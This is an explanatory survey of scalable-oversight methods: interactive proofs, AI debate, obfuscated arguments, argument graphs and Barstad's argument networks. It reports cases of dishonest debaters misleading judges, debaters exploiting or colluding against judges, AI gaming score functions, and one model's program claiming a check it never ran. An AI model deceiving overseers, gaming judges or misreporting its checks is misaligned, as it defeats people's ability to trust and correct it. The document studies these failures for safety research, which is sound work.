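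1. The prover claims that the total is 16 and sends the formula 4x + 6. This is supposed to be g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), the sum over both values of y with x left open. At x = 0 and x = 1 it gives 6 and 10, which add up to 16, so the verifier continues.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for x. Since 4x + 6 is then 26, the prover has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 26.
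3. The prover sends 10y + 8, which is supposed to be g(5, y). At y = 0 and y = 1 it gives 8 and 18, which add up to 26.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 78. The verifier works out g(5, 7) independently, gets 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, and accepts.

The verifier calculated only one value of g. That saves little work here, but a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion combinations of 0s and 1s, and the verifier would still need only 30 rounds and one value of g. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes this as converting a claim about 2^N values into a claim about a single random point.

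Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 17. It can't send 4x + 6, because the verifier would get 16. It might send 5x + 6, which gives 6 at x = 0 and 11 at x = 1. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of x, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend a total of 31, but the true total is 26. It might then send 15y + 8, which agrees with the true formula, 10y + 8, only at 0. If the verifier picks 7, the prover's formula gives 113, or 12 modulo 101. But g(5, 7) is 78, so the verifier rejects the claim.

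In each round, a lying prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks the one number where the false formula agrees with the true one. The chance of that is at most 1/101 per round, so a false total passes both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound: the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the size of the number system. With 30 variables, no squares or higher powers, and a prime near a billion billion instead of 101, the bound is about 30 in a billion billion.

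The protocol fails if the prover can predict the random numbers. A prover that knew the first number would be 5 could falsely claim a total of 17 and send the polynomial 60x + 29. At 0 and 1 the polynomial gives 29 and 89, which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 329, or 26 modulo 101, which is the true value, so the prover can be honest from then on.

In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger used Isabelle to prove that the protocol is sound. They wanted a machine-checked proof because published analyses of such systems often contain errors, including one that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

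### What IP = PSPACE says

Adi Shamir built on this method in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Fast" and "moderate" mean the time and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go with a limit on the number of turns. A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore convince a verifier of the answer, even though the verifier could never check every possible game.

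The proof relies on rewriting the problem as a formula that the verifier can evaluate at random points. In the example, the verifier needed g(5, 7), although the original question was only about 0s and 1s. That is easy with a formula, but if 1 means a lawyer considers a contract clause fair and 0 means the lawyer doesn't, nobody can ask the lawyer about 7.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions in a way nobody can write down as a formula. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false for problems that depend on a black box. Ordinary-language arguments nearly always depend on one, because somebody has to judge whether a study has a serious flaw or whether a clause means what its author intended.

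A single prover can still be enough in special cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a method for "robust" problems, where the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose an answer can withstand errors in 1% of the judgements. A prover defending a false answer must then misreport more than 1% of them, and 300 random checks would catch at least one misreported judgement more than 95% of the time. The actual protocol is more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and the prover has to commit to its answers in advance.

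Many important documents aren't robust in this sense. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

### Debate

Adding a second prover avoids the algebra. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, and developers would train both to win.

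"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in ordinary language about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob says Bali would be better. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination, because Alice should already have used her best objection to Bali.

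The same approach can settle a dispute about a huge calculation. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. She must split the range in two and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and she splits that one. The table shows the ranges he picks.

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
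| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge had to do seven additions and check one number. A range of a billion numbers would require about 30 additions. If Alice's original count had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob would have lost.

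Irving and colleagues prove that debate with a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this remains true when the problem depends on human judgement, because the judge only has to answer questions that make sense to a person. The theorem has demanding premises, however:

- both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly;
- each cares only about winning;
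- the judge gets the final step right.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) describes its theorem as an analogy, not a prediction about real AI systems. Whether debate works in practice depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it says researchers have to test in each setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that a real debate would have two equally capable debaters, one of them telling the truth. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced models might collude to deceive the judge.

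If the premises hold, the judge has little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple yes-or-no steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, that is about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

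### An error that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. With unlimited computing power he can always find out, but a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For example, dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite, but this calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13. A similar test shows that RSA-2048 is composite.

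Suppose the dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't feasibly calculate enough about the factors to say which. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and makes the same argument again. By the time the judge has a single number to check, that number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right.

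Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't think this particular example would defeat debate, since the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could make a similar argument for every question they had been studying, by repeating a simple recipe:

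1. Find a relevant claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Check that the claim would help your case even if it were false.
3. Assert it, and argue that your answer follows from it.

If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore be almost certain that at least one claim is false. False premises make it easy to defend a false conclusion, but neither side knows which claims are false.

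The judge couldn't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments about physics had already reached about 30 parts each when the debaters had worked out less than half of each argument. In the parts that the judge could assess directly, the debaters' answers differed by no more than "almost certain" versus "96% likely". A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect. They had stopped several simpler tricks by changing the rules, but had no fix for this one. They thought debate could support only arguments that were short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

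### Making the prover write out every step

One reply is to stop the dishonest debater from leaving large parts of an argument implicit. In the basic version of doubly-efficient debate, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one debater, Alice, has to write out her entire argument or calculation. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier results it depends on.

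The theorem shows that if the full argument has T steps, the honest debater can always win with work roughly proportional to T (more exactly, T log T) and a number of human judgements that doesn't grow with T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. An honest Bob can find the error by redoing every step, so a dishonest Alice cannot hide it. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, she would have to write out all the divisions, which are far too many to write.

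Questioning an argument instead of reading all of it works only if a model can write a complete argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. This excludes many things that experts know from experience. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident about something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable amount of time.

Another version allows for disagreement between people. In an example from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the other model challenges that number, the judge polls people to check it.

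This version works only if small errors in such estimates have a small effect on the final answer. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a given final answer must change by at most K percentage points, where K is the permitted limit. Averaging many people's opinions easily meets this condition, but determining whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one mistake reverses the answer.

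The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol still requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Its constants were probably chosen to make the proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also formalized this theorem in Lean, with slightly different rules and constants.

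### Asking how likely each step is to be wrong

Often nobody can write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob only has to give reasonable probabilities, rather than locate the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
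3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. If his new estimates imply a different probability for the larger claim, Alice is rewarded for having predicted the direction of the change and penalized for having got it wrong.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2. At the end, a person judges a claim directly, and Alice's last reward depends on how that judgement compares with Bob's estimate.

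Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, and Alice said that was too low. If his estimates for the smaller claims imply 90%, she earns 0.6 on average, before the rules adjust for the round. If she had said it was too high, she would have lost 0.6 on average.

Obfuscation no longer helps under these rules. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a huge composite number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, so he gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. If Alice doesn't know which it is either, she can beat his estimates only by luck. She will probably pick a range with no factors, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she then divides that range into ten in the same way, he is off by about one percentage point.

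According to the main theorem, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward, whatever Bob does, provided she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob also has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly the guaranteed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's strategy needs more computing power than Alice's, but by a limited factor. Alice therefore has an incentive to answer correctly, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate.

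Stability is the most important condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is "most studies find that it works". At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

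A mathematical proof is much less stable. If it has ten necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, so ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows, and developers need around ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of times Alice breaks up a claim. If she does this three times, into ten claims each time, an argument with 1,000 parts needs around 1,000 debates, which is no fewer than the number of parts to check. If ρ were 4, it would need around 64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

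The protocol may reject a correct argument from Alice if it is unstable, but she still can't gain by making a false one. A more practical worry is how much computation Bob's strategy needs. The proof's upper limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round, or about a billion for ten claims. A trained model might need much less.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol that handles the same stable problems and has guarantees for the worst case as well as the average.

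### Early experiments with debate

Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In many later experiments, the debaters also had information that the judge didn't. They could read a long story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help when participants lacked full access to the text. Michael and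 colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive helped further.

Part of this advantage comes from how researchers set up consultancy. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the human judges' mistakes in the 2023 experiment to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent can fix that by quoting the right passage. This helps the judge find evidence, which is different from helping the judge follow a difficult argument.

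In 2024 Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, though by a smaller margin. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judges, judges who watched a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question themselves.

### When a critic helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer form of consultancy, in which a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic based on the same strong model also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In both versions, the judge could see the whole problem and the solution.

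The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to judging correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Problems | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
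| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be chance. In the other three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the prover for producing it. With a simpler prompt, though, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points.

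Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if two conditions are both met: the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked solutions much less often once there was a critic, and treated the critic's objections as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

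Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so these experiments are better evidence for critics than for debate. The problems were also small enough for the judge to see in full, so the experiments don't test the idea behind the theorems, which is that a series of challenges can narrow a huge dispute to one step.

### People and models as judges

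Carro and colleagues tested people and models on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They collected 507 judgements from people.

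| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate with a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvements in the first, fourth and fifth rows were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way for people to oversee AI, but the main result is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised its accuracy by about nine percentage points. After the debate, its members were right 58% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The weighted vote did better, which suggests that several judges may be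 more useful than one.

Using more model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy with any of the voting or discussion methods. When several copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models.

Other results suggest that the best format depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges may have learned more from seeing the models attack each other's arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found that judges with greater general ability did better in debates,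 while the strength of the debaters made little difference. This is encouraging if it holds for much stronger debaters.

### Training models to debate

The theorems are about debaters that have learned to debate well, but most of these experiments used models that weren't trained to debate. An untrained model may make the judge's task easier by arguing badly for a false answer, or harder by missing the best objection to one.

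Researchers have only recently begun to test debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and kept that model fixed, so any improvement had to come from the debate rather than a better judge. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that training with debate makes a model exploit its judge less than ordinary training does. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

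## Arguments that are not proofs

Debate can address questions that nobody could settle with a proof, but the judge still has to decide which arguments withstand rebuttal. Researchers have tried to turn that decision into a calculation, as proof checkers do for mathematics. This is hard for ordinary arguments because their premises are often uncertain, their terms are often vague, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions.

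Even a valid argument is doubtful if it needs ten independent premises that are each 95% likely to be true, since the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Arguments that use vague terms can go from plausible steps to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a day is a reasonable time for a bank to decide on a loan, and one extra day never makes a reasonable time unreasonable. Adding a day 36,500 times then makes a century a reasonable time, and it is hard to name the day on which the argument goes wrong.

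*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning defeasible when the available information supports the conclusion but stronger or conflicting reasons may later defeat it. For example, a doctor who makes a sensible diagnosis from the first test results may rightly drop it after the next ones. Mathematical proof is different because a theorem stays proved whatever else people learn.

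### Which arguments stand

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate arguments that ignores their contents and looks only at which ones attack which. As *AMELIA* (2025) explains, each argument is a point in a graph and each attack is an arrow. Take three arguments about a painting:

- **A:** The painting is by Vermeer, because an expert says so.
- **B:** The expert's opinion counts for nothing here, because the seller paid her.
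- **C:** The seller didn't pay her, because the museum's accounts show that the museum did.

Dung defined several rules for deciding which arguments to accept. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a cautious one, which produces the "grounded extension". A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. For example, if C attacks B, and B is the only argument that attacks A, then the set containing C defends A. To find the grounded extension, a program starts with the empty set, collects every argument that the set defends, and repeats this with the new set until nothing changes.

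| Round | Accepted arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Nothing attacks C |
| 2 | A, C | C attacks B, the only attacker of A |
| 3 | A, C | No change, because nothing attacks C and so nothing defends B |

The program accepts A and C. If someone adds argument D, that the museum's accounts are forged, D attacks C. The program then accepts B and D and rejects A again.

Attacks can take different forms. C undermines B by contradicting one of its premises. B undercuts A by attacking the inference from the expert's opinion to the conclusion. Another argument, E, might rebut A by supporting the opposite conclusion: the painting can't be by Vermeer, because it contains a pigment first made after he died. A and E then attack each other. In a graph of A, B, C and E, the grounded extension contains only C, because no other accepted argument resolves the conflict between A and E. A less cautious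 rule returns two acceptable sets, A with C and E with C, and leaves the choice to the user. If the user says that chemical evidence outweighs an expert's opinion, the program ignores A's attack on E, so it accepts E and rejects A.

An argument that stands has survived only the objections in the graph. Before anyone thought of B, A would have stood unopposed.

Some systems also give each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and let arguments support one another. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one attacker of strength 0.8 and one supporter of strength 0.6. A common formula subtracts each strength from 1 and compares the results:

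(1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.6) = −0.2

The negative result lowers the claim by 20% of its starting value, to 0.4. If the same supporter appears twice in different words, the formula multiplies the two remainders:

(1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.04

The positive result closes 4% of the gap between 0.5 and 1, which raises the claim's score to 0.52. A system that accepts claims that score at least 0.5 would therefore change its verdict because someone repeated an argument.

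### What the graphs add

Han and colleagues tested graph methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and discussions. The questions included which side won a debate, whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the party that brought the case, and whether Wikipedia's editors deleted an article. In ArgLLM, an earlier method, a language model generates arguments for and against a claim and estimates their strengths, and a program computes the result. In Han and colleagues' own method, the model writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint, and the calculation starts from the estimate of a "decision model", which returns probabilities instead of text.

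| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly | 74.4% |
| Asking the decision model directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM (its better version) | 65.7% |
| Han and colleagues' method | 78.4% |
| The same method, starting from 0.5 | 74.8% |

The graph adds little here. Starting from 0.5, it does about as well as asking the language model directly, and most of the remaining gain comes from the decision model's own estimate. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones. Many of the questions are also about who persuaded an audience rather than who was right.

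For fact-checking, Han and colleagues treat each retrieved passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the system draws an arrow from the more credible one to the less credible one. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline mentioned a burn, but according to the article, vomiting had caused a tear. A model rated the article's text at 0.62 for credibility and the headline at 0.40, so the text defeated the headline, and the system correctly answered no.

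In six tests, this method scored 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points higher than a language model that read the same passages. These gains are small enough that chance may explain some of them. ArgRAG, an earlier graph system, did worse than the language model in all six tests. With ten passages per question, the program accepted every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, so the graph usually gave no basis for trusting some passages over others.

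### Deciding what counts as an attack

Once somebody has drawn the graph, a program can calculate the accepted set exactly. Deveci and colleagues compared their program with an independently written one on 11,400 sets of rules and premises, and the two agreed on every argument's status. Language models are much less reliable at this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave completely correct answers to 45% of 1,440 problems about constructing, evaluating and changing such arguments. It therefore makes sense to have a language model translate plain English into formal rules and a program work out what follows, as *ABDA-NL* (2026) does.

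But the program takes the arrows as given. If the model that draws the graph leaves out the arrow from C to B, the program accepts B and C and rejects A. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) trained a model to label pairs of claims as support, attack or neither. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.81 on short texts in which people had already marked the claims. If a model gets 80% of labels right and its mistakes are independent, it gets both arrows in the painting example right 64% of the time.

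Bowers and Ludäscher describe a much larger graph. They had a language model read 164 pages of briefs from a Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights tester could sue a hotel she never meant to stay in. The model listed 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 support relations. It also wrote a program that confirmed that every relation connected two arguments in the list. The program also printed a message that the arguments were in a possible chronological order, but it did so without testing the order.

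The model then counted 19 arguments against the tester's right to sue and 21 for it, and its output suggested that the case was close. But 11 of the 21 came from a single brief that outside organizations filed in her support. The hotel filed the last brief, so nobody could answer the new arguments in it. A program that accepts any argument that nobody has attacked would favor the hotel for filing last.

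Developers often use another language model to review the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested such a reviewer on graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. It detected 96% to 100% of most kinds of planted structural defect, such as a missing field or a duplicate label. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on the same graph sometimes changed between runs. It sometimes mistook a premise that blocked an argument for one that supported it.

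Bąba and Chudziak propose that ordinary programs check the structure of every graph first, leaving language models and people the questions that no program can settle. That is sensible, but whether one claim counts against another is one of those questions. People can disagree about whether a payment from the seller discredits the expert or only looks bad, and whoever draws the arrow from B to A has already decided that it discredits the expert. *IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2026) lets users overrule the model's labels, which at least makes the decision visible.

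### Argument networks and wiggle-room

Tor Okland Barstad has proposed a different use of graphs, for a future in which people have a superhuman AI that they can't trust. The AI would have to accompany its answer with an argument network, a complete argument that the answer does what people asked for. Nobody appears to have tested the idea. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI breaks its argument into small pieces. Each piece is either an assumption or a step from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and the conclusion of one piece can serve as an assumption in another.
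2. Other programs predict how human reviewers would judge each piece on its own. The reviewers wouldn't need to know what the whole argument was about, and it would be better if they didn't.
3. A score function combines these predictions into a score for the whole network.
4. People trust the answer only if the score is high.

A reviewer might need an hour to judge one small step, so people would judge only a few steps themselves, mainly to test the predictions. Reviewers could say how confident they were. They would also answer questions about the argument's form, such as whether a step relies on an unlisted assumption.

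The score function could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. It could penalize ambiguous words and long chains of reasoning, or allow only a few fixed patterns of argument. It could also simulate errors by giving each step a chance of being wrong and counting how often the conclusion is still supported. If one chain of steps holds up in 90% of runs, then with a second, independent chain that is equally reliable, at least one holds up in 99%. Barstad notes that the simulation must allow for steps that are likely to fail together, such as the same inference stated in different words.

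The AI would still be trying to get a high score, whether or not its answer was right. Barstad's main safeguard is a test for what he calls wiggle-room. People ask the AI for the best network it can build for a claim and the best it can build against it. If both score high, the score function has wiggle-room, and a high score isn't a good reason to believe anything. AIs would earn rewards for finding such pairs, which would expose weaknesses in the score function. Barstad compares this to setting rules for a magician, who would find it much harder to fool an audience with a ball and cup that the audience supplied.

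The loan argument shows how the test could work. If it is split into 36,500 steps, reviewers might accept every step, because nobody who sees only day 212 and day 213 would call one reasonable and the other not. The same kind of step also supports the opposite conclusion. A century is too long, and one day less never makes an unreasonable time reasonable, so a single day is too long as well. Both networks score highly and contradict each other, so the score function fails the test.

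A score function can also pass the test for a bad reason, such as giving high scores only to arguments for conclusions its author likes. Barstad would let AIs propose score functions, but only short ones built from approved parts, and would hide the argument's topic from those parts. He would then apply the wiggle-room test to the score functions themselves, by asking AIs to find two permitted ones that favour opposite conclusions.

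### Objections to argument networks

The proposal depends on accurate predictions of human judgement. Barstad replies that these are easy to test, because people can ask real reviewers the same question and compare their answers with the prediction. The predictor could give no answer when its confidence was low, and people could use several predictors built in different ways and trust them only where their predictions match.

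The predictions that matter most are about arguments from a superhuman AI, and Barstad thinks it may be too dangerous to show people many of those. The predictors would then be tested on safe material but used on unsafe material. Barstad suggests having AIs compete to expose one another's bad predictions and rewarding short, general programs, which have less room for hidden exceptions. But he accepts that an AI might guess which predictions nobody will check.

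A consistent set of arguments can also share one error. If all the reviewers believe the same false premise, arguments that use it will score higher than arguments against it. The wiggle-room test will then find no contradiction, even though the conclusion is wrong. Barstad grants that little wiggle-room is necessary for a good score function but not sufficient. He proposes experiments in fields where people already know the answers, to learn when the test can be trusted. This seems the right response, although the results may not carry over to questions on which everybody is mistaken.

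An argument can be flawed even when each step looks sound. A word can change meaning between steps, or two assumptions can be plausible separately but not together. Barstad proposes that the AI define its terms and mark where it uses them, and that reviewers judge whether the pieces fit together. He also suggests having a rival AI try to extend a finished network until the network contradicts itself. This would catch the flaw in the loan argument, but it might miss one that leads to a false conclusion without a contradiction.

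Some arguments may not divide into pieces that a person can judge. Barstad admits this, but says that only a few arguments need to divide this way, since an AI can search for another argument for the same conclusion. For instance, instead of explaining a long proof, it could write a theorem prover and argue that the prover is reliable.

Good arguments on both sides of a question are normal in Dung's framework, whereas in Barstad's, two high-scoring networks for opposite conclusions mean that something has gone wrong. A score function strict enough to prevent such contradictions might rule out most arguments in law or politics, although an AI could still argue rigorously that the evidence is balanced or that a claim is 70% likely. Barstad calls the range of questions that a score function can handle its reach, and expects that people may have to give up some reach to reduce wiggle-room.

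### Judging an argument in pieces

Barstad's plan relies on an older idea called factored cognition, in which many people each do a small part of a hard mental task without seeing the rest. In 2020, the research organization Ought reported an experiment that tested this on arguments. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the other steps.

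The participants caught some of the bad arguments by spotting implausible steps. But they disagreed about individual steps so often that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps. Ought also had programmers work in relay, each spending a few minutes on a problem before passing it on, but the results were poor.

Barstad was not surprised that people do badly in a few minutes. He answers that his reviewers would have much longer, and that only the most reliable reviewers' judgments need to be counted. More time would probably reduce careless mistakes, but it would help less if participants disagreed because each step was unclear without its context.

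Language models that graded proofs piece by piece also had mixed results. Barkallah and colleagues' method may have worked because each block came with its premises written out. Mathematicians can usually say which premises a step needs, but a claim about a film review could depend on the entire review.

### Is it easier to persuade than to do good work?

All these schemes assume that people can recognize a good argument more easily than they can produce one. This assumption has been debated in AI alignment because some researchers hope to have AI systems do alignment research and people check it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022). He finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of a good one. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic research in general.

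A discussion of the plan *A minimal viable product for alignment* opened with the objection that choosing the proposals that look best to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. One critic illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals would convince an expert and 2^100 of those would work, an AI that picks a convincing proposal at random has a one in 2^100 chance of picking one that works. Tightening the standard for what looks convincing may not help, because the AI needs some separate pressure towards the truth.

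A defender of Leike's plan answered that the same count would also rule out trusting human researchers, since most of the persuasive papers a person could write are wrong too. The count also gives the same result however skilled the evaluator is, which suggests it leaves out something important. The critics replied that people don't pick ideas at random from everything that sounds convincing. A researcher can examine the thinking behind an idea, and an honest researcher's mistakes aren't selected for being hard to see, but an AI trained to win approval has neither safeguard. The count is a poor estimate of how often an AI would be wrong, but the critics identified a real difference between human researchers and such an AI.

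Both sides also appealed to cryptography, where recognizing a good cipher seems easier than inventing one. One participant pointed out that cryptographers spent far more effort learning what makes a cipher weak than designing AES, a widely used standard, and still couldn't prove AES secure. On that view, evaluation looks easy only after a field has done most of its work. Alignment is a much younger field than cryptography, and its central terms are vaguer.

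The defender conceded that in a short evaluation it is easier to fool people than to do good work. But he thought that with more time, and with informed critics pointing out holes, good work would soon become the easier way to win approval. This seems plausible for errors that a critic can demonstrate, but less so for obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw, or for errors that the critics share.

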